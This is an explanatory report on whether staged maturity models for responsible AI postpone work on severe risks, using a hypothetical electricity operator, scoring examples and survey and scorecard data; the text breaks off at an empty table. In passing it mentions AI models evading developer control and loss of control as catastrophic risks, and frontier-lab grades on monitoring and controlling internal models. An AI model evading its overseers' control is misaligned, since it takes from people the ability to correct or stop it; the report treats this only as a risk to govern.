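# Do staged maturity models in AI governance postpone the hardest risks?

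## What is a staged maturity model, and what would count as postponing a risk?

A maturity model is a scale of ordered levels that describes how developed an organisation's practices are and what it should do next. Software engineers and cybersecurity managers have used such scales for decades. Technology companies, consultancies and academics have since written them for responsible AI, the practices organisations use to manage AI harms such as unfairness, privacy loss, unreliability and insecurity. Organisations that build governance this way often start with policies and inventories, move on to common harms, and expect to reach the rare and very severe ones later.

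In its first year, a hypothetical electricity network operator writes an AI policy and lists every AI system it uses. In its second year, it tests its hiring and billing tools for bias. The list also includes a tool that recommends how to reroute power after a fault, and the operator intends to let the tool eventually carry out its own recommendations. A bad enough rerouting error could black out a city. Everyone at the company agrees that this is the gravest risk on the list, but work on it has no date because it belongs to a maturity level the company has not reached. The company is not negligent, since it does each task properly and in the recommended sequence. The concern is whether the sequence itself delays the gravest work, and whether the delay ever ends.

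### Where the levels come from

The idea of stages came from management writing. *A Survey of Maturity Models from Nolon to DevOps* (2019) traces it to a 1973 *Harvard Business Review* article in which Nolan described six stages by which a company gains control over its information technology, though he never used the term "maturity model". Philip Crosby's book *Quality is Free* (1979) introduced the familiar grid of five stages, from "uncertainty" to "certainty". According to C2 Wiki's *Quality Management Maturity Grid*, Crosby described each stage along six dimensions, including managers' attitude to quality and the cost of quality as a share of sales. A company could use the grid to compare where it was with where it wanted to be.

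Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey took it to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, when the US government was looking for a way to judge its software contractors. This work led to the Capability Maturity Model, which *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes in full. At level 1 ("initial"), work is ad hoc and success depends on individuals. At level 2 ("repeatable"), projects track their cost, schedule and functionality. At level 3 ("defined"), the whole organisation has one documented process. At level 4 ("managed"), it also measures that process and its products quantitatively, and at level 5 ("optimizing"), it uses the measurements to keep improving. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every goal in every area of practice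 that the model assigns to that level.

Paulk and colleagues estimated that an organisation could take several years to move from level 1 to level 2, and would then usually need about two years for each later step, or about six more years to reach level 5, the top level. In 1993 they knew of only a few organisations or projects at levels 4 and 5, and had defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

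Organisations usually find their level by answering questions about themselves. The Software Engineering Institute released a questionnaire in 1987 as a simple aid, and Paulk and colleagues complained that people too often mistook it for the model. The use of questionnaires has carried over to AI. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) offers 60 statements for an evaluator to score, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". Such statements show whether an activity takes place, but much less about whether it suits the danger. *The CASE Framework* (2026) finds the same weakness in the maturity models now appearing for AI agents. The electricity operator could score well on dozens of statements without having done anything about its rerouting tool.

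*Maturity$^2$* (2026), which assesses maturity models for replacing encryption methods, distinguishes descriptive use, for measuring and comparing, from prescriptive use, for guiding improvement. A purely descriptive model does not postpone anything, but delay becomes possible when managers use the levels to schedule work. The Capability Maturity Model can easily be used this way because its levels are supposed to help an organisation set priorities, although Paulk and colleagues say that it does not prescribe how to improve.

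### Ordered levels and separate dimensions

Many maturity models have dimensions as well as levels. A dimension is an area of practice, such as training, documentation or security. A model's design determines whether its dimensions must advance together or can advance separately.

The Capability Maturity Model's successor, CMMI, has a "staged" form and a "continuous" form. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* explains that in the staged form, an organisation completes a fixed group of process areas to reach level 2, then another group to reach level 3, and so on. In the continuous form, the organisation chooses which process areas to improve and raises each on its own scale from 0 to 3. The staged form yields one number for the whole organisation, while the continuous form yields a profile with a level for each process area. *Understanding Model Representations and Levels* (Chrissis, Konrad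 and Shrum, 2004) lists as one merit of the continuous form that an organisation can choose the order of improvement that best reduces its own areas of risk.

CMMI assigns Risk Management to level 3, so an organisation at the bottom of the staged path finishes all of level 2, including planning, monitoring and supplier agreements, before it formally takes up risk management. That could take several years if the 1993 estimate still held. An organisation on the continuous path could start with risk management. The example illustrates how staging can delay work on risk, but it isn't evidence about AI harms, because this process area belongs to project management and mostly concerns threats to a project's own success.

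CMMI's staged path is less strict than it looks, though. Organisations may start an improvement "anytime they choose", including one from a higher level, with only a warning that such work is at risk without its foundation. Paulk and colleagues had likewise held that skipping levels is counterproductive but that a level 1 organisation may still benefit from a level 3 practice such as peer review. Researchers can test whether the lower levels are foundations by checking whether organisations that skip them do worse.

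*Towards a maturity model for crypto-agility assessment* (2022) adopted strict levels because they are far more widely used than the alternative and easier to understand. Microsoft's *Background to CMMI* says that the single level is what most managers and executives understand, although the continuous form is closer to Crosby's grid. Dotan and colleagues object that existing AI maturity models assume one trajectory, such as policy before practice, when small companies often do the reverse. One start-up told them it feared a poor score for lacking written policies even though it was already doing the work.

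Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) go further in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Two of them had earlier published a five-level ladder, but after interviews with eighteen senior practitioners they replaced it with eight separate dimensions and dropped the idea that higher is always better. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the more authority an organisation gives an AI system, the stronger its assurance, containment and oversight need to be. For the electricity operator, this would mean modest controls for a tool that only recommends actions, and stronger ones from the day it starts to act.

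### Severe risks, and who faces them

The EU's AI Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. By that measure, a frequent small harm and a rare enormous one can be equal risks. Here, a severe risk means a possible harm that is very large, very widespread or impossible to undo, whatever its probability. It makes sense to separate severity from probability because an organisation can learn from a hundred small billing errors and correct them, but some harms can't be corrected afterwards.

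Catastrophic risk is the extreme end of severe risk, such as mass casualties or loss of control over an AI system. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. ASIS, an association of security professionals, cites an international expert report which found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

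Different organisations face different parts of this range. The electricity operator is a deployer, an organisation that uses or adapts AI systems built by others. A deployer's severe risks come from where it puts the system and what it lets the system do. The AI Act's list of serious incidents gives a fair idea of these risks: a death, serious damage to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout caused by a rerouting tool's error could kill more than 50 people and still fall outside California's definition, because the statute's list does not include unintentional errors.

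A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. California applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer's severe risks come from the model's own abilities and reach every customer who uses it. The AI Act calls these "systemic risk", a term it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A deployer has little control over whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, and a frontier developer cannot inspect every control room. It would be wrong to fault the electricity operator for having no programme to prevent bioweapons misuse, or to excuse a frontier developer for lacking one because most firms have none.

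### Staging by readiness and staging by hazard

The term "staged approach" covers two different practices. In staging by readiness, an organisation moves to the next level when it has completed the previous one. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, for example, Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) tell users to satisfy all the criteria of one level before moving on. The pace therefore depends on the organisation's own progress. If the electricity operator takes five years to complete its inventory, it can't start on the higher levels until then, however dangerous the rerouting tool has become.

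In staging by hazard, an organisation has to move to the next level when its system becomes dangerous enough to need it, even if the organisation's paperwork is behind. California's law takes this approach. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, possibly with several tiers, and how they apply mitigations based on assessment results. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are also staged by hazard.

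Both kinds of staging can act too late. Staging by readiness is late when the organisation moves up the levels more slowly than the danger grows. An interviewee at a national government ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the relevant policies were still being written. Staging by hazard is late when nobody notices that the system has crossed the threshold, when the developer moves the threshold, or when the safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or size of a harm, and its lead time is the time between starting work on it and having it in operation. If the threshold is set at the point where the danger arrives, a safeguard with a two-year lead time will be two years late even if everyone follows the plan.

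The two can be combined. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes that organisations reach level 4 of its scale before they deploy any high-consequence AI model. Slow progress then delays the deployment, and the safeguard still comes first. This suits deployers well, because they can often decide when their gravest hazard arrives. The electricity operator, for example, can keep an engineer in charge of the switches. A frontier developer has less control over the timing, because a dangerous ability may appear in a finished model before anyone has decided to deploy it.

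### Late start, late finish and indefinite postponement

The claim that staged models postpone the hardest risks can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest claim is that staging makes an organisation begin its severe-risk work later than it otherwise would. Good support would be a comparison showing that firms on a staged model began this work later than similar firms without one, or internal plans in which the work waits for an unrelated level to be completed. If the two groups began at the same time, the claim would fail. Staging could even make the work start earlier. The electricity operator might never have noticed its rerouting tool without the inventory, and a staged model cannot delay work that a firm would otherwise never have done.

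A late finish is more serious. Write *s* for the date on which work on a safeguard starts, *L* for its lead time and *h* for the date on which the hazard arrives. The safeguard is late if

*s* + *L* > *h*.

Suppose the operator plans to hand over the switches at the end of year four, and the safeguard takes eighteen months to put in place. Work must then begin by the middle of year three. If the operator spends two years on policy and bias first and starts at the beginning of year three, the safeguard is still ready in time despite the late start. If it starts at the beginning of year four, the safeguard arrives six months after the hazard. To support this version, a researcher needs a dated case in which the hazard was present, the safeguard was not, and an earlier start had been possible. This version fails for that case if the safeguard was working when the hazard arrived. It also fails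 if the safeguard needed five years, because no ordering of the work would have met the date, and the fault would lie with the decision to go ahead.

In practice, *h* is the hard quantity to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities advance quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Because acting early carries its own risk, starting late is not always a mistake.

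The strongest version is indefinite postponement, in which a task never starts or never finishes because other work always goes first or its starting condition keeps changing. This can't be observed directly, and a snapshot is especially weak evidence for it. Dotan and colleagues cite 2022 figures showing that 76% of large companies had made AI ethics commitments, hired staff for them or spoken publicly on the subject, while 2% kept a log of AI incidents. The figures don't show when, if ever, the companies without a log would start one.

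Better evidence would come from following the same organisations over time and from the rules they work under. Under staging by readiness, signs of postponement would be organisations that stay for years below the level where severe risks appear, or lower levels that gain new requirements as fast as organisations meet the old ones. Under staging by hazard, the sign would be a developer that repeatedly raises or redefines a threshold as its models approach it. California's law should make such moves easier to trace, because a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Evidence against postponement would be organisations that climbed the levels in order and completed their severe-risk work, or developers that reached a threshold they had set in advance and put the promised safeguards into operation.

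## Where do responsible AI maturity models place severe risks?

Most responsible AI maturity models do not assign severe risks to a particular level. Their levels describe how thorough and consistent an organisation's practices are, whatever harm those practices address. Where severe risks fall depends indirectly on the level at which teams learn to set priorities and on how the scores are combined.

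### Microsoft's pyramid

Vorvoreanu and colleagues developed Microsoft's model through interviews and focus groups with 90 practitioners and specialists. Its 24 dimensions each have five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. The dimensions form a pyramid, with organisational foundations such as leadership, policy and tooling at the base. The middle layer is team approach, meaning how people from different disciplines work together. The top layer is responsible AI practice, which includes identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risks. Practice depends on maturity in both lower layers, and the foundations often have to be in place before the rest can progress.

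None of the 24 dimensions is about severe harm. Privacy and security have one each, while safety comes up in the general dimensions on risk. The electricity operator's rerouting tool would therefore first appear under "Identifying RAI risks" ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). At level 1 of that dimension, teams hear about risks only from outsiders such as auditors or the media. At level 2, an employee may discover one by chance. At level 3, teams investigate occasionally, but some give up on responsible AI altogether because they can't choose between risks. At level 4, they do systematic impact assessments and know their risks well, but still "struggle to prioritize them". They settle priorities only at level 5, through detailed cost-benefit analysis.

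The neighbouring dimensions are similar. In mitigation, a documented strategy for prioritising harms appears at level 5. In monitoring, teams look out for unforeseen failures from level 4, and have plans for responding to failures, such as shutting a component down, at level 5. On this scale, a plan for switching off a faulty rerouting tool would count as leading practice, although most network engineers would want one before the tool controlled any switches.

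Vorvoreanu and colleagues call level 5 "highly aspirational" and expect most organisations to be at the lower levels for now. They also require users to complete one level before starting the next. Together, these seem likely to cause delay, because the ability to decide which risk matters most comes at a level that many organisations may never reach.

The example given for the rule covers only one dimension, though. A team at level 5 in identifying risks must also be able to do what level 4 describes. The rule does not require the operator to reach level 4 in documentation before it assesses the rerouting tool. Across dimensions, the model claims only that progress on one often depends on progress on another. The levels also describe what teams can typically do, and they do not require a level 2 team to leave a grave risk alone once it has found one.

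Other advice in the model works against delay. Vorvoreanu and colleagues want organisations to use it as a map, and consider looking ahead to the higher levels more important than working out the current one. They advise organisations to choose which level to aim for, and not to average scores across dimensions, because some dimensions matter more than others. An operator that followed this advice could read the description of level 5 on the first day and write its shutdown plan that month.

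Vorvoreanu and colleagues also expect the lower levels to take more effort than the upper ones, contrary to the common assumption that the hardest work comes last. Leaving levels 1 and 2 can mean creating new processes, while later steps may only formalise existing ones. For severe risks, this means the last steps should go quickly, but an organisation that climbs in order spends most of its time reaching them. If the operator needed three years to reach level 3 and one more to reach level 5, it would be able to set priorities only in year four.

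The academic version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), keeps the 24 dimensions and the pyramid but presents them more modestly, as an "initial step" towards a maturity model. It also finds that responsible AI work needs to start early in an AI system's life, which is hard to reconcile with postponing risk practice until the foundations are finished.

### How an average hides a missing safeguard

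Microsoft advises against averaging, but other models depend on it. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) presents a model built to measure many companies at once, and uses it to survey executives at 1,000 large organisations. Each organisation receives two scores out of 100, an organisational score for areas such as governance, training and leadership, and an operational score for safeguards on the AI systems themselves. For both, a score of up to 12.5 is level 1, up to 37.5 is level 2, up to 62.5 is level 3, up to 87.5 is level 4, and anything higher is level 5.

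For the operational score, respondents first select the risks that are relevant to their AI systems. They then see a list of measures for those risks only, and report how far they have got with each, from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". A fully operational measure earns 100 points and any other answer earns 0. The score is the average. If *n* measures are relevant and *k* of them are fully operational, then

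score = 100 × *k* / *n*.

Every measure is therefore worth the same 100/*n* points, however large the harm it prevents. This scoring is compensatory, meaning that strength on one item can offset weakness on another.

Suppose the electricity operator selects four risks and answers as follows.

| Risk selected | Measures listed | Fully operational |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 5 | 5 |
| Transparency | 4 | 4 |
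| Security | 5 | 5 |
| Reliability | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

With 16 of 20 measures in place, the operator scores 80. That puts it at level 4, defined as having "a wide range of risk mitigation measures" fully in operation. But the four missing measures all concern reliability, the gravest risk for a tool that reroutes power. They could be handling model errors, preparing a failover plan, deliberately trying to make the system fail, and testing it across a wide range of scenarios. If the operator completed any two, it would score 90 and reach level 5, even if it still had no failover plan.

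Suppose the executive who fills in the survey never selects reliability. Its six measures then drop out of the calculation, and the operator scores 100 because it has all 14 of the rest. It has gained 20 points and reached the top level by overlooking its gravest risk, and the network is just as dangerous. Conversely, a company's score will usually fall when it recognises a new severe risk, and stay lower until it has built the safeguards. Reuel and colleagues found that companies naming more risks tended to have lower operational scores. They suggest that more risks make mitigation more complex, but the averaging could explain part of the pattern.

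The all-or-nothing marking stops companies from raising their operational scores with plans and pilots, but it puts safeguards with long lead times at a disadvantage. An operator that is a year into an eighteen-month failover project gets the same zero as one that has not begun. A manager who wants a better score by the end of the year would do better to choose a safeguard that takes less time to build.

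Some severe risks drop out before any scores are calculated. The closest the survey's list comes to severe risk is "societal risks", with examples such as threats from semi-autonomous decisions, threats to political stability and national security concerns. But the matching dimension, "societal and environmental wellbeing", has only one question, about environmental footprint, and its measures include carbon impact statements and energy-efficient infrastructure. That heading lists no measure for a company's safeguards against national security threats, however strong they are. The company might get credit elsewhere, because measures such as misuse testing and outside audits can reduce severe risks as well as ordinary ones.

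The survey's wording may also have led executives to overlook severe harms such as a blackout. In the 2025 version of the paper, Reuel and colleagues say they told participants that responsible AI means building and deploying AI "with good intention to empower employees and businesses" and to have a fair and positive effect on customers and society.

The organisational score has the same weakness. It averages eight components, each worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. A company could score 75 on seven of them and 0 on risk mitigation, meaning it has no process for reducing the risks it has identified. Its average would still be just under 66, or level 4. Reuel and colleagues describe risk management as judging the likelihood and impact of risks to prioritise them, but a company earns points for having such a framework, regardless of which risks it prioritises.

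None of this requires the operator to work in a particular order. It could build its failover plan first, but the scoring system gives it no incentive to, because the plan earns the same number of points as anything else on the list.

### Several paths, and a warning about appearances

Dotan and colleagues designed a maturity model that lets an organisation progress along several paths. They based its statements on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

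An evaluator rates each statement, or group of related statements, as low (one point), medium (two) or high (three) on three metrics. Coverage is how much of the relevant work the organisation does. Robustness is how regular, systematic and well resourced that work is. Input diversity is how many kinds of people, inside and outside the organisation, contribute to it. A total of 9 points becomes a score of 5, 8 becomes 4, 6–7 becomes 3, 4–5 becomes 2, and 3 becomes 1.

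This scoring also lets high ratings offset low ones. The electricity operator might run well-staffed reviews of bias and privacy, consult widely about them, and never examine the rerouting tool. If the evaluator rated its coverage low and the other two metrics high, the total would be 7 and the score 3. An organisation with medium ratings on all three metrics, including some attention to its gravest risk, would also score 3. The coverage rating falls when an organisation leaves something out, but the guidelines include no instruction to lower it further when the omission is more dangerous.

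Evaluators can then average the scores for each of the four pillars of NIST's framework (mapping risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the whole effort) or for each area of responsibility, such as fairness, privacy or security. Dotan and colleagues recommend averaging by area to expose companies that boast about one or two areas and ignore the rest. These averages would make the operator's gap easier to see, although every statement within an area would still have equal weight.

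They considered building the model on the EU's AI Act instead, but decided against it partly because many of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and they wanted a model for every AI system. This made the model broader but left it without a ready-made way of sorting systems by danger. In its framework, NIST does ask organisations to put their highest risks first, but the averages do not reflect that.

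The timing of the model's questions could cause actual delay. Evaluators use only the statements that suit a system's current life-cycle stage, so that organisations aren't asked irrelevant questions. Dotan and colleagues give the example of NIST's item on monitoring after deployment, which covers overriding the system, responding to incidents and taking it out of service. They treat it as relevant only once the system is deployed. An operator that used the questionnaire as its to-do list would not come to the question of an override until the rerouting tool was already in use. If the override took a year to build, it would be a year late. The questionnaire is meant for evaluation, and an operator can start sooner, but the questions would not prompt it to.

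Dotan and colleagues also warn about ethics washing, in which a company looks responsible without reducing harm. They advise suspicion when a company scores well on governing and badly on the other three pillars, because it may be writing policies it does not carry out. They admit that their model is open to ethics washing, since it scores processes and not whether harm has fallen. As a partial remedy, they require evaluators to cite evidence for each score. A 2026 self-assessment by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, is stricter. Respondents who cannot point to a document, policy or metric may claim at most 2 out of 5. This makes exaggeration harder, but a company with excellent records of minor work would still score well.

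### Starting with data and privacy

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a four-stage model in 2021 that identifies which subjects firms address first. "Lagging" firms are starting out and focus on data and privacy. "Developing" firms expand into other areas and begin to write policies. "Advanced" firms improve on data and privacy but lag on what BCG calls human-related advances. "Leading" firms perform well in all seven of BCG's areas.

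One of those areas, "Human plus AI", includes preserving people's authority over AI systems. At the electricity operator, that would be an engineer's power to overrule the rerouting tool. If BCG includes this in human-related work, firms are still behind on it in the third of four stages. By contrast, firms attend to privacy from the beginning, perhaps because privacy law pushes them to.

BCG's stages describe how firms' attention tends to shift, and firms don't have to follow them. The danger is that a firm will mistake the usual order for the right one. If the operator copied that order, it would address data protection before human control over the power network, regardless of which failure would be worse.

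### Models from 2025 and 2026

Many of the latest models focus on getting value from AI and cover risk as one topic among several. In June 2026, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which developed the original Capability Maturity Model, released an AI Adoption Maturity Model with the consultancy Accenture. It has five levels, from "exploratory" to "future-ready", and eight dimensions, one of which is risk and governance. According to Accenture (2026), an organisation's maturity depends on how well it implements, governs and sustains key practices across those dimensions. The institute's webcast series presents the model as a way to get value and a return on investment, and to prioritise activities quickly (SEI, 2026).

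The developers reviewed more than 100 earlier AI maturity efforts. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* lists three gaps they set out to fill: a lack of measurable criteria, limited ability to adapt to rapid advances in AI, and inconsistent definitions of practices. It does not list weak treatment of severe harm, and neither launch announcement mentions catastrophic risk. Launch announcements are fair evidence of what the developers thought the field lacked, though poor evidence of the model's detailed criteria.

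CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, received an AI extension in 2026 that does mention severity. CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) lists safety as one of eight domains, covers "societal safety" under it, and gives its purpose as reducing "the severity and likelihood of AI-related harm". It also distinguishes AI that helps a person decide, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that acts alone, and the shift to acting alone makes the rerouting tool dangerous.

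However, safety is optional in a formal appraisal. According to ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration*, the required domains are data, security, and at least one of development and services. An organisation adds other domains if it considers them relevant to its business objectives and use of AI, so the electricity operator could complete an appraisal without including safety. As in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, the organisation decides whether its most serious risk is in scope.

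Other new models cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *AgentStripes* (2026) compares these models and finds little validation for several of them. One, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, has five levels and twelve domains but has so far been tested only in a simulation. *The CASE Framework* reports that higher maturity went with fewer incidents in that simulation. Another model rests on one practitioner's account of four months' work. However, these models do not assess whether a control suits the danger, so a high level may mean only that an organisation applies the wrong control consistently.

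Security maturity models measure something similar. Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* describes a model with twelve categories and five levels, which also records whether an organisation hosts its own AI or uses a provider's. OWASP, a software security foundation, has a model with three levels, which Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* describes as running from ad hoc awareness to integrated, continuously optimised processes. Knowing where an AI system runs helps with security, but it does not distinguish a chatbot that answers billing questions from a tool that controls switches.

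A few recent proposals do consider danger when ordering the work. *AGL-1* (2026), a governance design for companies, advises building the first controls for the riskiest "execution paths", the routes by which an AI system's output turns into action. Under that advice, the rerouting tool would come before the hiring tool in year one. But *AGL-1*'s maturity questions focus on the gaps that expose the company most, and a company's exposure can be much smaller than the public's. An operator with good insurance and limited liability might lose less from a blackout than the city would.

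*The Moral Check* makes level 4 a condition for deploying high-consequence AI and requires both a score of at least 80 points and a pass at a separate gate. The gate is important because the 80-point threshold would not protect anyone by itself if the points were a simple average. The operator in the earlier example had exactly 80 points but no failover plan.

Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026) criticise existing AI maturity models as linear and too focused on large enterprises. They offer small and medium-sized firms four development paths that reflect these firms' differing circumstances and limited resources. However, being free to choose among paths and starting points does not give a firm a reason to start with its gravest risk.

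A grading scheme can score severity directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades frontier developers, includes a criterion on prioritising severe and probable risks, worth 15% of the marks for risk-modelling methodology. A developer that loses those marks can still make them up on other criteria.

### Features that delay and features that omit

Only a few features of these models can delay work on severe risks. Microsoft's model places the ability to prioritise at level 5 and bases risk practice on foundations that may take years to build. Dotan and colleagues' questionnaire covers overrides and incident response only once a system is in use. These features cause delay only if managers treat the models as timetables, which Vorvoreanu and colleagues discourage and Dotan and colleagues do not require. BCG's order causes delay only if firms copy it.

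Averages, equal weights, self-selected risks and optional safety domains let an organisation deal with its gravest risk first, but they also let it reach a high level without dealing with that risk at all. Such an omission could be a more lasting problem than postponement. An organisation that keeps climbing will eventually reach the work assigned to level 5, but it can complete every level without starting work that the model does not require.

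The two faults also need different repairs. Moving prioritisation from level 5 to level 1 would help an operator that knows about its rerouting tool and is waiting to deal with it, but not one whose questionnaire never mentioned the tool. That operator needs a question about its worst possible failure, and a scoring rule that withholds the top score until it answers.

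## Does work on severe risks lag in surveys and scorecards?

Work on severe risks appears to lag in both surveys and scorecards. Few deployers say they are working on these risks, mostly because few consider them relevant to their organizations. Frontier developers get their worst grades for planning how to control future AI systems, although some do as well on testing for other severe risks as they do on everyday harms. Neither the surveys nor the scorecards show that staging causes the lag.

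### How mature deployers say they are

The best recent figures on deployers come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents in detail. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. The sample spans many industries, and since only a few companies build frontier models, nearly all of these organisations must be deployers.

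McKinsey converted the answers into a maturity score of up to 4. At level 1, an organisation has developed foundational practices; at level 2, it is integrating them; at level 3, it has all the necessary practices in place; and at level 4, it runs a comprehensive and proactive programme. The average rose from 2.0 in the previous survey to 2.3, so the typical organisation is still integrating foundational practices. Only about 30% had reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in controls on AI agents.

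The rise is weak evidence that individual firms moved up. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the previous survey, which had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries and scored four dimensions of practice. The new survey had fewer respondents and added a fifth dimension, for AI agents. As Stanford HAI notes, it also had no respondents from China.

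### Risks that firms name and risks they work on

Respondents also marked which of 15 risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. The last column below is the mitigation figure divided by the relevance figure.

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
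| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 78% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 67% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |
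| National security | 12% | 6% | 50% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 71% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 75% |

The widest gap in percentage points, 15, is for autonomous or unintended actions, the category that best fits the electricity operator's rerouting tool. In its commentary, McKinsey instead stresses intellectual property and privacy, where the gaps are 11 and 10 points.

If firms neglected risks because they were severe, the severe ones should have the lowest ratios. National security fits this pattern, since only half as many firms mitigate it as consider it relevant, but the ratios for physical safety and political stability are in the middle of the table. Environmental impact has the lowest ratio, and explainability, which is not in itself a severe harm, also has a low one. Cybersecurity does not fit either, because a cyberattack can be catastrophic, yet the ratio is 85%.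 The figures at the bottom of the table are imprecise, though. In a sample of about 500, 4% is roughly 20 organisations, so a handful of different answers would change the ratio for political stability considerably.

Difficulty explains some of the rest. A firm can check a chatbot's answers for accuracy with ordinary testing, and can hire security staff who draw on decades of practice. It has fewer ready-made tools for explaining a model's decision or restraining an agent. In the same survey, 36% of respondents named gaps in tools and controls as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale. Novelty may matter too, since autonomous actions and resource misuse were new to the survey's list of risks.

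Exposure fits the pattern best overall. The five risks that more than half of firms consider relevant all have ratios of 78% or higher, and of the other ten, only reputation does. Firms routinely encounter inaccurate outputs, and the law requires them to deal with privacy. More respondents (60%) named the EU's data protection regulation as an influence on their responsible AI decisions than named any other rule.

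Some of the firms in the 15-point gap may be safer than they look. Concern about security and risk was the most common obstacle to using agents at full scale, named by 62% of respondents. A firm that keeps its agents out of sensitive work for that reason has a good safeguard, but might not describe it as active mitigation. The same would be true of the electricity operator if it kept an engineer in charge of the switches. Other firms may be less safe than they look, because "actively mitigated" could mean anything from a full programme to one person reading about the problem.

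For severe risks, more respondents drop out when judging whether a risk is relevant than when mitigating it. About 93% did not consider physical safety relevant, and 88% did not consider national security relevant. Many were probably right, since an insurer that uses AI to summarise claims has little reason to worry about injuring anyone. An electricity operator that gave the same answer would be making a serious mistake. The published chart combines all industries, so a reader can't tell how many of the 93% resemble the insurer rather than the operator. Separating them would require data on what each firm lets its AI systems do.

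### Where the new effort went

Comparing the two surveys gives a rough idea of where firms put their extra effort. The share of firms with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. The share mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points, and the share mitigating cybersecurity risks rose by 8. For every other risk, the share rose by no more than 3 points. It went from 4% to 6% for national security, stayed at 3% for political stability, and fell from 9% to 5% for physical safety.

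One would expect this pattern if firms wrote policies first, then worked on common harms and left the severe ones for later, or if most firms had no severe risks to work on. The change in the sample could explain small movements such as the one in physical safety. In the earlier answers, 9% of respondents said they were mitigating physical safety risks, but only 6% considered them relevant. Some firms must therefore have been mitigating a risk they had not marked as relevant, so the ratios in the table are approximate.

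Higher maturity did not make firms more confident about handling failures. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share rating their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Only 8% of organisations, about 40 firms in the latest survey, reported any incident, so the percentages could easily shift. Most firms have therefore had little practice responding to AI failures of any size.

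Such self-reports may be inflated. A 2021 BCG survey found that 55% of respondents had overestimated their organisation's responsible AI maturity. If executives still overestimate as much, the true average is below 2.3 and fewer firms are mitigating risks than say so. BCG also found that the dimensions firms neglected were the difficult ones, which supports difficulty as an explanation and suggests that the pattern predates the current wave of generative AI. But a difficult dimension is not necessarily a dangerous one, so the finding does not show that firms were avoiding their gravest risks in particular.

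### Grades for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Twice a year it publishes a scorecard of leading AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades.

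The "current harms" domain covers how a company's models behave now, including their results on safety benchmarks and protection of users' privacy, and how the company responds to serious incidents. The "existential safety" domain covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators are the company's strategy, monitoring and control of models used internally, technical safety research, and support for outside researchers.

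No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. Anthropic received a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. The other six companies failed existential safety. For current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C-, Meta and DeepSeek received a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed.

The report's text gives the highest existential safety grade as C-, but the highest in its table is D+. The grades given here follow the table.

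Three earlier editions allow comparison over time: *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. Each cell below gives the grade for current harms, then the grade for existential safety.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
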